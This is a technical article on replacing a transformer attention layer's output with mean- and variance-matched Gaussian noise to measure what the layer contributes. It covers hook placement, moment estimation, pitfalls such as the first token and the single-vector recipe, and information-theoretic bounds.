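# Replacing a Transformer's Attention Output with Matched Gaussian Noise to Measure What the Layer Contributes

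## Attention layers, the residual stream and the idea of ablation

Matched-noise replacement tests how much a transformer depends on what one of its attention layers computes. The experimenter runs the model on some text, overwrites the layer's output with random Gaussian numbers that have the same mean and variance as the real output, and measures how much the model's predictions change. The transformer is the neural-network architecture behind nearly all current large language models, and attention is the part that lets the model use earlier words when it predicts the next one. The test belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain how trained networks produce their outputs by examining their internal computation. Few researchers have used exactly this replacement, and much of the relevant evidence comes from similar, more common methods, such as overwriting the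 output with zeros or with an average.

### Inside a transformer layer

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. It then keeps one running vector per token position. Every layer reads from these vectors and adds to them, so at any depth each vector equals its token's embedding plus everything earlier layers have added at that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel between layers, because it does no processing of its own. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token.

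Each layer has two parts, an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a small feed-forward network. The attention block has several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies a normalised copy of the residual stream, written $\hat{x}_i$ for position $i$, by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It uses the queries and keys to compute how much weight each position gets, then adds up the values using those weights.

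To find the weights for position $i$, the head takes the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$. It divides these scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a query vector, and passes them through a softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The results are the attention weights $a_{ij}$. The head then forms the weighted sum of the values and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_O$, which projects the sum back to the width of the residual stream. For head $h$ the output is

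$$o_i^{h} = W_O^{h} \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}^{h}\, W_V^{h}\, \hat{x}_j .$$

If a head puts 0.9 of its attention weight on one earlier token, its output is close to a projected copy of that token's value vector. The remaining 0.1 of the weight mixes in other tokens' value vectors.

The layer sums the outputs of its heads and adds the total to the residual stream. The MLP reads the updated stream and adds its own result:

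$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \sum_h o_i^{h}, \qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}\!\left(\text{norm}(x_i^{\text{mid}})\right).$$

Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) write in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that most current language models use the same two steps. "Attention output" here means the sum $\sum_h o_i^h$ for a whole layer, or the term $o_i^h$ when an experiment concerns one head.

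Working code usually stacks the weighted sums of all the heads into one long vector instead, then multiplies it by one output matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this gives the same result as running the heads independently and adding their outputs, so an experimenter can overwrite one head without changing the others. Some experimenters overwrite before the output matrix and some after it, and the choice affects which directions in the residual stream the replacement can change.

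### What overwriting the output blocks

In a standard transformer, normalisation and the MLP act on each token position separately, so only attention carries information from one position to another. The theory behind *Sightline* (2026), a method for summarising data flow in applications built on language models, depends on this fact.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a made-up example of how attention heads and MLP neurons work together. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". In the first layer, an attention head copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". In the second layer, an MLP neuron responds to both words together and raises the score of "Prize". If someone overwrites the head's output, the neuron receives "Peace" without "Nobel", and the completion fails.

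Overwriting one layer's attention output blocks only that layer's transfer of information between positions. With a replacement $\tilde{a}_i$, the first half of the update becomes $x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \tilde{a}_i$. The term $x_i$ is the skip connection, which carries the stream around the block, and it still delivers the token's embedding and everything that earlier layers brought in from other positions. The MLP still runs with its own weights, but its input now contains the replacement. "Nobel" also remains in the stream at its own position, so in a richer model a head in a later layer could still fetch it.

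Replacing the attention output also blocks a little more than the transfer of information between positions. The sum in the head formula includes $j = i$, so part of the output at a position can be computed from what that position already held. At the first position in the text, the whole output is computed this way.

Ablating a layer also affects later layers, which compute their queries, keys and values from the altered stream, so their attention weights change too. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) set head outputs to zero and prevented this shift by reusing the attention weights from an intact run, so that only the downstream values could change. The results were similar with and without this precaution.

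Ablation results from a standard transformer may not carry over to other architectures. In models with parallel blocks, such as Google's PaLM, the MLP takes as input the residual stream as it entered the layer, so overwriting the attention output doesn't affect the MLP in the same layer. In hybrid models, state-space layers take the place of some of the attention layers, so attention is no longer the only route from one token to another. Hyper-connections, a newer design, keep several residual streams side by side, usually no more than four, and mix them between layers. According to *GHC* (2026), which extends the design, several recent large language models have adopted a simplified form of it.

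### Ablation as an intervention

Ablating a component means overwriting its output during a forward pass (one run of the model from input to prediction) to see how the model behaves without it. This is an intervention, unlike two other common methods that only involve observation.

The older method is to read the attention weights, which show which tokens each position drew on and by how much. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace how these weights lost credibility as an explanation. In 2019 Jain and Wallace found that radically different attention patterns could yield identical predictions. Serrano and Smith found in the same year that removing the tokens with the highest weights often changed little, while removing tokens with low weights sometimes badly damaged the result. The head formula suggests why, since a weight $a_{ij}$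 gives only a value vector's share of the sum. The vector may be tiny, or the output matrix may send it in a direction that no later layer responds to.

The other method is to train a probe, a separate classifier or regression that learns to predict some property of the input from the model's internal vectors. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

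An ablation compares two runs on the same input with the same weights. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the altered run in the notation of causal inference as $f(x \mid \text{do}(c = \tilde{h}))$, the model's output on $x$ when someone sets component $c$ to the value $\tilde{h}$ by hand. The ablation effect is the difference between the two runs in some chosen measure. In the notation of Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, it is

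$$\Delta = \mathcal{P}(\mathcal{M}^{\setminus \mathcal{A}}) - \mathcal{P}(\mathcal{M}),$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the intact model, $\mathcal{M}^{\setminus \mathcal{A}}$ the model with component $\mathcal{A}$ ablated, and $\mathcal{P}$ the measure, often the loss (a score for how wrong the predictions are). If the loss on a set of texts rises from 2.0 to 2.3, the ablation effect is 0.3. Only the value of the component changes by decree. The model recomputes everything downstream of it, and nobody retrains anything.

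A network has no "off" value, so ablating a component means replacing its output with something else. Even zero is an arbitrary choice, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). Zero ablation replaces the output with a vector of zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on another, randomly chosen input. Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson proposed, uses the constant that damages the model least. Matched noise is a random Gaussian draw with the same mean and variance, and sometimes the same covariance, as the output it replaces. In *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) substitute such noise for single heads in models that process both images and text.

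Matched-noise ablation is easy to confuse with causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 and which also uses Gaussian noise. In causal tracing, the experimenter adds noise to the token embeddings, and the corruption spreads through the whole model. Matched-noise ablation leaves the input intact and replaces one component's output with noise.

### Containing, using and needing information

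Three similar questions about an attention output are whether it contains a given piece of information, whether the model uses that information on the task at hand, and whether the model could do the task without it. People often answer one of these questions with evidence for another.

In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) give an example of information that a model's residual stream contains but the model does not use. They trained small transformers to report the digit at position $D$ when a number $N$ is written in base $B$. For 255 in base 16, the digit at position 0 is 15. The standard method divides $N$ by $B^D$, rounds down and takes the remainder modulo $B$. The models reached 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base not seen in training. Probes on the residual stream at the token for $D$ recovered the quotient $N/B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 0.96, where 1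 is perfect. This probe result alone does not show that the model computes the quotient there and passes it on.

Then the researchers intervened. They replaced the keys and values that the answer positions read from the $D$ token with those from another prompt. When the other prompt differed only in $N$, or only in $B$, every answer stayed as it was. When it differed only in $D$, 99.84% of the answers switched to the other prompt's answer. The answer positions were taking one thing from that token, namely which digit the prompt asked for. The quotient was present, and this route did not carry it to the answer. (The replacement here was a real activation from another input, as in resample ablation, and not noise.)

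A representation can also affect a model's output without being easy to decode. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in object-counting vision transformers, swapping certain middle-layer tokens flipped the model's answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from those tokens.

Testing whether a model uses information therefore requires an intervention that removes it. Jiang (2026) shows in *Refit the Probe* that an intervention can easily fail to do this. He deleted the direction in the model's vectors that a probe relied on, then trained a new probe on what remained, and the new probe regained the original accuracy in every case he tested. After such a deletion, neither a large drop in performance nor a negligible one shows whether the model needed the information. Overwriting an entire attention output leaves much less room for the information to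 remain, at least within that output. Even then, a clear effect establishes only what Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call causal relevance in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, and does not establish what the component computes.

It is harder to tell whether the model could manage without the output, because the answer depends on what else is available. Darade and Thorat also blocked the answer positions from attending to the $D$ token, layer by layer. Blocking this attention in layers 4 to 9 alone left accuracy at 99.75%. Blocking it in layers 0 to 2 reduced accuracy to 55.85%, and blocking it in the remaining layers as well reduced it to 32.06%, so the later layers' attention to $D$ did help when the early layers couldn't attend to it.

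Language models contain many such fallbacks. Heimersheim and Nanda compare them to an OR gate. If either of two heads is enough, ablating one changes nothing, even though the model was using it. The compensation is usually incomplete. They cite an estimate that later components make up for about 0.7 of what the ablated one contributed, so the ablation effect shows only about 0.3 of its contribution. This compensation is usually called self-repair, which suggests a mechanism that switches on after damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, think the name is misleading. In their experiments, most of the compensating components were already counteracting the ablated component in the intact model, and ablation only removed what they were counteracting.

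Ablation also gives a model no time to adapt to the loss of a component. Hu and colleagues recall an experiment on zebra finches in which silencing a brain region disrupted the birds' song at once, while permanent damage to the same region caused a deficit from which they recovered. A model trained from the start without the component might do nearly as well as the original, and an ablation run cannot test this. In the sequence-labelling networks of *Beyond receptive fields* (2026), ablation and retraining results differed by roughly a factor of ten when the network's normalisation pooled statistics along the sequence, because removing the component also removed a path that other parts of the network shared.

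## How the matched noise is built

Matched noise started out as part of a method for explaining image classifiers. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, wanted heatmaps of the image regions that a trained network relies on. Their method mixes noise into the output $R$ of one layer, then searches for the mixture that hides as much of $R$ as possible while the network still gets the answer right:

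$$Z = \lambda R + (1-\lambda)\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_R, \sigma_R^2).$$

The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and can differ for every entry of $R$. At 1, the entry passes through unchanged, and at 0, noise replaces it entirely. The noise has the same mean $\mu_R$ and variance $\sigma_R^2$ as the feature it replaces, both estimated from data. The researchers matched these statistics, and reduced the signal as they increased the noise, because the network was already trained. Its later layers had adapted to inputs of a certain spread, and adding noise to the full signal would have widened that spread.

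The mixture's variance matches that of $R$ exactly only when $\lambda$ is 0 or 1. With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.5, signal and noise each contribute a quarter of $\sigma_R^2$, so the mixture has half the variance of $R$. Schulz and colleagues point out in an appendix that $\lambda$ and $R$ both depend on the image, which causes a further mismatch. Matched-noise ablation avoids both problems because it uses only $\lambda = 0$.

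When the researchers extended their search until noise replaced everything in ResNet-50, a standard image network, the probability of the correct class fell to 0, as expected, since the later layers had no other input. When noise replaces an attention output, however, the skip connection still carries the residual stream to the later layers.

Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, applied the method to BERT, an early transformer for text. They kept the matched mean and variance to preserve the magnitude of the next layer's input. But they put the noise after a whole layer, usually the ninth of twelve, so it replaced the residual stream rather than the attention output, and the experiment doesn't isolate what attention outputs contribute. Deleting the 11% of tokens that the method ranked as most important in film reviews lowered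 the probability of the target class by 0.229, compared with 0.090 for integrated gradients, an older ranking method.

Later researchers differed on whether to keep the matching. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers*, kept it and applied the noise to several layers at once. Work on models that pair images with text mostly dropped it. In *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023), the size of the noise is a tunable setting. *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* (2025) assumes zero-mean noise and then seeks to remove the random sampling. Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, used zero-mean noise with a single variance per input, which a small added network learns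 to predict.

This is probably acceptable for heatmaps, which mainly have to rank regions correctly. But an ablation measures the size of the effect, which depends directly on the scale of the noise. The single-head replacement by Qin and colleagues is therefore the closest descendant of the original method.

Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, raises the more basic objection that noise inserted into a finished model tests it under conditions that were absent from its training. Murphy instead built a noisy channel into each of the 36 heads of a small vision transformer and trained the model with the channels in place, penalising the information they carried. Accuracy on a 100-class image task ranged from 69.2% with no attention to 78.2% for the ordinary model. Matching the moments only partly answers the objection, because the noise has a familiar scale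 but the vectors did not occur in the model's training. Murphy's results, however, describe a specially trained model and not the one that people already use.

### Where to write the noise

In GPT-2 small, each layer has 12 heads, and each head produces 64 numbers per token, so the stacked vector that enters the output matrix $W_O$ has 768 numbers. A single head's 64 numbers can be replaced with noise only before the multiplication by $W_O$, because afterwards each of the 768 numbers can contain a contribution from every head.

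This mistake is easy to make, and Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found it in existing code and measured its effect. In the copying task, the model saw four words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. Huang zeroed each of the 144 heads in turn, once correctly and once by zeroing 64 numbers of the finished output instead. The two sets of effects were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.057$), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In a smaller model, DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001.

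Huang used zeros, but the error came from where they were inserted, so noise in the same place would cause the same error. A simple safeguard is to test the hook, the code that intercepts the model's values during a run. Huang's tests confirmed that the correct hook changed only the intended slice and that removing the hook restored the original output exactly.

For a whole layer, either location works, and the finished output is the more convenient. The experiments in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) intervened there, just before the output joins the residual stream, partly because the hook is simpler to write. (Those experiments disturbed the output and did not replace it with matched noise.)

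Whether the noise is drawn before or after $W_O$ still affects what "matched" means. If the noise has the right mean and full covariance before $W_O$, it also has them afterwards, because $W_O$ turns a covariance $\Sigma$ into $W_O \Sigma W_O^\top$ for real outputs and noise alike. Matching only the variances before $W_O$ does not generally match them afterwards. A single head in GPT-2 small can write to at most 64 dimensions of the residual stream, but noise drawn after $W_O$ with 768 separate variances would spread over all 768. Drawing the noise before $W_O$ keeps it within the head's own dimensions. Murphy's channels are also located before $W_O$.

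### Whose mean and variance

Below, $u$ is the vector the experimenter overwrites, either before or after $W_O$, and $d$ is its number of coordinates. The mean and variance of the noise could come from any of several samples.

The experimenter usually runs the intact model on a dataset of many texts, saves $u$ at every token, and computes a mean and a variance for each coordinate. The choice of texts affects what the ablation removes. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) makes this point about mean and resample ablation, which delete whatever varies across the chosen texts and preserve whatever is constant. It also applies to matched noise, because the noise is centred on the mean. If every text in the sample is a question about a capital city, anything the head writes for all such questions is in the mean, so the ablation preserves it. If the sample were general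 web text, the ablation would remove most of it.

A finer version computes the moments separately for each token position. Li and Janson did this for their mean ablations, averaging over 20,000 samples at each position, and one can treat variances in the same way. Pooling all positions makes the noise too wide, because

$$\text{pooled variance} = \text{average variance within a position} + \text{variance of the position means}.$$

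The second term measures differences between positions, so this spread doesn't appear at any single position. Computing separate moments for each position removes the term, but the noise still carries information about its position. It also requires enough texts that reach each position. Li and Janson had prompts of uneven length when optimising their constants, so they used one shared constant for every position from the end of the shortest prompt onwards.

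The third possibility needs no dataset, so it can be used without preparation while a model is generating text. The experimenter treats the $d$ coordinates of the current vector $u$ as the sample and computes one mean $m$ and one variance $v$ for all of them. Qin and colleagues appear to use this method, since they describe the replacement as working directly on the current input, without external samples. However, their formula contains a covariance matrix, and they do not explain how to get one from a single vector.

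When several layers have noise at once, the noise in an early layer changes the outputs of the later ones. Hong and colleagues took the moments for every layer from a run without noise. If they had measured the moments again after each disturbance, the noise would have matched a model that was already damaged.

### Drawing the noise

With a dataset, the experimenter can match either the $d$ variances alone or the full covariance matrix, which also records how coordinates vary together. The matrix has $d(d+1)/2$ distinct entries, which is 2,080 for a 64-number head and 295,296 for a 768-number layer. A covariance estimated from $n$ vectors has rank at most $n-1$, so with fewer than 769 vectors the noise for such a layer would have no variance in some directions. Pooling tokens across positions easily provides enough vectors, but estimating a separate covariance for each position may not, because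 each text contributes only one vector per position.

Schulz et al. and Jiang et al. matched only the variances, and both acknowledge that treating the coordinates as independent is generally wrong. They could accept this error because it can only make them overestimate the information in the layer. In an ablation, however, ignoring the covariance could make the measured effect either too large or too small.

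Another choice is whether to draw new noise at every token or use one draw for the whole sequence. *Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis* (2026) shows that when an attention head averages independent noise from several positions with fixed weights $w_j$, the standard deviation of the noise shrinks by the factor $\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}$. A later head that spreads its attention evenly over 100 noisy positions therefore receives noise a tenth as strong as a head that attends to only one.

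A single shared draw does not average out this way. The attention weights sum to one, so the same random shift passes through at full size, however widely the head spreads its attention. Fresh noise should therefore disrupt later heads that average over many tokens less than a shared draw does, since a shared draw behaves more like a random constant added to the entire text. This reasoning assumes fixed attention weights, but in a real run the noise changes them too. There seems to be no direct experimental comparison, so a study should at least state which version it used.

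The dataset recipe looks like this:

```
# 1. Moments, from intact runs on a sample of texts
for each text:
    run the model and save u[t] at every position t
for each position t:                      # or once, pooling positions
    mu[t]    = mean of the saved u[t]
    Sigma[t] = covariance of the saved u[t]    # or only its diagonal
    L[t]     = a matrix with L[t] L[t]^T = Sigma[t]

# 2. Noisy run on a test text
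when the forward pass reaches u:
    for each position t:
        z    = d fresh draws from N(0, 1)  # or one z for the whole text
        u[t] = mu[t] + L[t] z
continue the forward pass and record the loss
```

The single-vector recipe skips the first stage:

```
when the forward pass reaches u:
    for each position t:
        m    = mean of the d entries of u[t]
        v    = mean of (entry - m)^2 over those entries
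        z    = d fresh draws from N(0, 1)
        u[t] = m + sqrt(v) * z
continue the forward pass and record the loss
```

### What the single-vector recipe lets through

Noise generated with moments from a dataset is statistically independent of the current input, so replacing the attention output with it is a total ablation. (Position-specific moments fall slightly short of this, since the position is itself a fact about the input.) The single-vector recipe instead computes $m$ and $v$ from the output it is supposed to remove, so the noise retains some information about that output.

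What gets through is mainly the length of the vector. The squared length of $u$ is the sum of its squared coordinates, and by the definition of the variance this equals

$$\|u\|^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{d} u_k^2 = d\,(m^2 + v).$$

Each coordinate of the noise is $\tilde{u}_k = m + \sqrt{v}\,z_k$. Since $z_k$ has mean 0 and variance 1, the expected value of $\tilde{u}_k^2$ is $m^2 + v$. Adding up $d$ coordinates gives

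$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde{u}\|^2 = d\,(m^2 + v) = \|u\|^2 .$$

For example, if a head outputs $u = (6, 0, 0, -2)$, the mean is 1. The deviations from the mean are 5, −1, −1 and −3, and the average of their squares is $v = 9$. The squared length of $u$ is $36 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 40$, and the formula gives the same value, $4 \times (1 + 9) = 40$. Each coordinate of the noise is 1 plus 3 times a standard normal draw. If the draws are 0.5, −1.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the replacement is $(2.5, -2.6, 1.9, 3.7)$, with a squared length of about 30. If the head then produced $(0.6, 0, 0, -0.2)$ at the next token, the same vector at a tenth of the size, the expected squared length of the noise there would be 0.4. The noise scrambles the direction at both tokens, but it is still about ten times longer at the first.

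With only four coordinates, the length of a single draw can differ substantially from the original. The standard deviation of the squared length is $\sqrt{d\,(2v^2 + 4m^2v)}$, which is 28 in the example, or 70% of the expected value of 40. As a fraction of the expected value, the standard deviation shrinks as $1/\sqrt{d}$. With the same $m$ and $v$, it is about 18% for a head with 64 coordinates and 2% for a vector with 4,096, so nearly every draw of a wide vector has close to the original length.

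The noise loses most of the direction of $u$. The expected dot product between $u$ and its replacement is $d\,m^2$, or 4 in the example, against a squared length of 40. If $m$ is near zero, the two are close to perpendicular on average. Multiplying by $W_O$ afterwards does not remove the information the noise carries about $u$, because the expected squared length still rises and falls with the current $m$ and $v$. After the multiplication it is $m^2\|W_O \mathbf{1}\|^2 + v\,\|W_O\|_F^2$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones and $\|W_O\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of the matrix.

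The single-vector recipe is therefore a partial ablation, and how much this matters depends on the head. If a head writes a long vector when it detects a feature and a short one when it doesn't, later layers can get this information from the length alone. A small ablation effect then doesn't rule out that the model was using the length. Taking $m$ and $v$ from another text, or from a pool of texts, fixes this but requires having those texts available.

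Many statistics functions, including PyTorch's, divide by $d-1$ instead of $d$ when computing variance. In the example, this gives $v = 12$ and an expected squared length of 52, which is larger than the original vector's squared length. With 64 coordinates, the excess is below 2%.

### What remains unmatched

Even with separate means and full covariances for every position, the noise matches only the first two moments of one vector at a time, so the shape of the distribution can still be wrong. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) plotted the distributions of individual coordinates of attention outputs before $W_O$ in RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. Most were symmetric around zero, with either a Gaussian or a double-exponential shape. A minority were off-centre, and some had two peaks.

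A double-exponential distribution has heavier tails than a Gaussian with the same variance. It produces a value more than four standard deviations from the mean about once in 290 draws, against about once in 16,000 for the Gaussian. If a head conveys something through rare spikes, matched noise will rarely reproduce them. If a coordinate's distribution has two peaks, the Gaussian puts most of its values around the mean, which may lie in the gap between the peaks, where real outputs seldom fall. Pochinkov and colleagues compared several replacements but not matched noise, so their plots show the mismatch but not its effect.

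Qin and colleagues say that they do not assume Gaussian head outputs and use the noise only to remove what a head carries about the current input. This is a fair defence of using the noise for removal, but it does not show that later layers process the noise as they would an ordinary output.

Matched noise also lacks much of the dependence between values in the real outputs. If it is built from variances alone, its coordinates are uncorrelated. Using the full covariance reproduces the linear correlations but misses other patterns, such as two coordinates that are never large together. Outputs at neighbouring tokens are usually related, for example when a head copies from the same earlier word several times in a row, but noise drawn separately for each token loses this relationship. Replacing several layers' outputs with independent noise also removes any coordination between them.

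The relation to the residual stream deserves more attention, because it undercuts the original reason for matching. Since the next component reads the sum of the stream $x$ and the attention output $o$, the variance of that sum is what counts. For each coordinate,

$$\operatorname{Var}(x + o) = \operatorname{Var}(x) + \operatorname{Var}(o) + 2\operatorname{Cov}(x, o).$$

Independent noise has zero covariance with the stream, so the last term disappears. Suppose the stream has variance 4, the attention output has variance 1, and the layer tends to cancel part of what is already in the stream, with a covariance of −1. The real sum has variance 3, but with perfectly matched noise it has variance 5. If the layer tends to reinforce the stream, the variance with noise is too small instead. Schulz and colleagues did not face this problem, since their noise replaced everything the next layer received.

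The experimenter can't restore the covariance without making the ablation partial again, because the noise would have to depend on the current stream.

### The first token

The first position in a text can distort the moments. A head's output there depends only on the first token, and many models begin every text with the same start marker, so the output at that position is identical in every text. It can also be very different from the outputs at other positions.

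Pooling position 1 with the other positions can greatly inflate the variance. For example, say texts have 100 tokens and a coordinate always equals 50 at position 1 but has mean 0 and variance 1 at positions 2 to 100. The pooled mean is 0.5 and the pooled variance is about 25.7, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 5, which is five times too large at 99 of the 100 positions. A large ablation effect could then come mostly from the oversized noise.

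Computing separate moments for each position avoids the inflation, but it leaves zero variance at position 1, so the "noise" there equals the original output. This does little harm, since position 1 receives no information from other tokens.

Overwriting the first position with ordinary-sized noise is risky because, in many language models, heads in later layers direct much of their attention to the first token regardless of the text, so a disturbance there can reach every later position. It is safest to exclude the first position when computing the moments and to leave its output intact in the noisy run. If the experimenter overwrites it, a second run that leaves it intact will show how much of the effect came from that token. The moments must also exclude padding, the filler that brings short texts in a batch up to equal length.

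## What information the noise removes

Matched noise carries no information about the current input text if its mean and variance come from a dataset. Zeros and averages don't either, so noise and mean ablation both remove this information when they replace the whole output. They differ when they replace only part of the output, and also in their effect once the replacement is added to the residual stream.

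### Independence from the input

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For an input $X$ and a replacement $A$ it is

$$I(X;A) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(X,A)}{p(X)\,p(A)}\right],$$

in bits if the logarithm has base 2 and in nats if it is the natural logarithm. If $A$ is independent of $X$, the joint probability $p(X,A)$ equals $p(X)\,p(A)$. The fraction is then always 1, and its logarithm is 0. Noise with dataset moments meets this condition because nothing about the current text goes into the draw. A constant meets it too, since it is the same for every text. Zeros, the mean and matched noise all leave exactly zero bits about the input in the attention output.

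Matching the noise to the attention output doesn't help remove information. *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* points out that any noise distribution would work if the noise is independent of the features, and that the Gaussian is just easy to calculate with.

Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement is independent of the input, and partial if it may depend on the input. Resample ablation is total, even though it inserts a real output, because the information in that output is about some other text. Adding Gaussian noise to a component's value without removing the value is partial.

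One popular method removes only some of the information, by replacing an output with one from a closely related prompt. For example, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The experimenter runs the same sentence with different names and copies a head's output from that run into the original one. The copied output contains no information about the original names, but it still reflects the rest of the wording, which later layers may be able to use.

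Independence is a stricter condition than zero correlation. If a head's coordinates average zero, noise from the single-vector recipe is uncorrelated with the output it replaces but has roughly the same length. If a head's 64-number output vectors are ten times longer for half of all texts than for the other half, the length of the noise almost always reveals which half a text belongs to, which is nearly one bit of information.

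### Replacing part of the output

The mixture that Schulz and colleagues used, $Z = \lambda R + (1-\lambda)\epsilon$, runs from the intact output at $\lambda = 1$ to full replacement at $\lambda = 0$. Between these ends a constant can't do the job of the noise. With a constant $c$ in place of $\epsilon$, $Z$ would be a shrunken and shifted copy of $R$, and anyone who knew $\lambda$ and $c$ could recover $R$ exactly. All the information would survive at any $\lambda$ above zero. (The narrowing theory lets the variance of its noise go to zero to get rid of the randomness. In that limit its $\lambda$ rescales the features but no longer restricts the information in them.)

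How much information survives at a given $\lambda$? Consider one coordinate with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and hold $\lambda$ fixed. If the real output is $r$, the mixture follows a Gaussian distribution:

$$Z \mid R = r \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}\big(\lambda r + (1-\lambda)\mu,\; (1-\lambda)^2\sigma^2\big).$$

The mutual information between $R$ and $Z$ is the average divergence of this distribution from $P(Z)$, the distribution of $Z$ over all inputs. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a measure of how much one distribution differs from another; it is zero if they are the same and never negative. Calculating $P(Z)$ would require integrating over every value that $R$ can take, and there is generally no formula for the result. Schulz and colleagues therefore put the noise distribution $Q = \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2)$ in its place. Multiplying and dividing by the density of $Q$ inside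 the logarithm shows what the substitution costs:

$$I(R;Z) = \mathbb{E}_R\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P(Z \mid R)\,\|\,Q)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P(Z)\,\|\,Q).$$

They keep the first term and drop the second. Since the second term can't be negative, what they keep can only be too large. The argument works for any $Q$, so a poor choice makes the bound looser but never invalid. (Jiang and colleagues use the same bound for BERT, but their equation has the two distributions in the last divergence swapped.)

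The first term compares two Gaussians, for which there is a formula. For a particular $r$ it gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = -\ln(1-\lambda) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-\lambda)^2 + \lambda^2\,\frac{(r-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2} - 1\right].$$

The average of $(r-\mu)^2$ is $\sigma^2$, so the average over all inputs simplifies to

$$-\lambda(1-\lambda) - \ln(1-\lambda).$$

At $\lambda = 0.5$ this is $-0.25 + 0.693 = 0.443$ nats, or 0.64 bits. Signal and noise each contribute $\sigma^2/4$ to the variance of $Z$, so if $R$ is itself Gaussian, the true value is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+1) = 0.5$ bits. The remaining 0.14 bits are the term that Schulz and colleagues dropped, which is nonzero because the mixture has only half the variance of $Q$.

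The averaged bound depends only on the mean and variance of $R$, but the true value depends on the whole distribution. The table compares a Gaussian $R$ with one that is always exactly one standard deviation above or below the mean, with equal probability.

| $\lambda$ | Bound (bits) | True value, Gaussian $R$ | True value, two-valued $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
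| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 3.19 | 3.18 | 1.00 |

A quantity with two possible values can't carry more than one bit, so at $\lambda = 0.9$ the bound is more than three times too high. This matters for attention outputs because a minority of their coordinates have two-peaked distributions.

Correlations between coordinates also loosen the bound. If two coordinates are always equal and each receives its own noise at $\lambda = 0.5$, together they carry 0.79 bits about the output, but their separate bounds add up to 1.28 bits.

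In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) found that the overestimate was worst in early layers. They applied the method to successive layers of VGG-16, an image network, using a photograph of a broom. The heatmap highlighted the broom in the deeper layers, but the broom faded in layers closer to the input because the inflated information penalty led the search to cover even useful features with noise.

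Small amounts of information per coordinate can add up. With $\lambda = 0.1$ in all 768 coordinates of an attention output in GPT-2 small, the bound is 17 bits, slightly more than needed to identify one token in the model's vocabulary of 50,257. The true figure for independent Gaussian coordinates is about 7 bits. An output that is "90% noise" can therefore still carry a good deal of information to later layers, and only $\lambda = 0$ removes all of it. Adding matched noise to an undamped output removes even less. The signal and the noise then have equal variance, as they do at $\lambda = 0.5$, so half a bit per Gaussian coordinate remains.

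### When zero bits means "not necessary"

Schulz and colleagues note that if the bound is zero for a region of the image, the true information is guaranteed to be zero too. The network therefore reached its answer without anything from that region, so the region was not necessary for the prediction. They add that the network may still use the region when no noise is added.

The paper's discussion of images with several objects of the same class shows why the caveat is needed. If a photograph contains two dogs, either one is enough for the network to answer "dog", and the search may cover the other with noise to save bits. The covered dog then scores zero, even though the intact network may well have used both. Because the search involves randomness, heatmaps can also differ somewhat from run to run.

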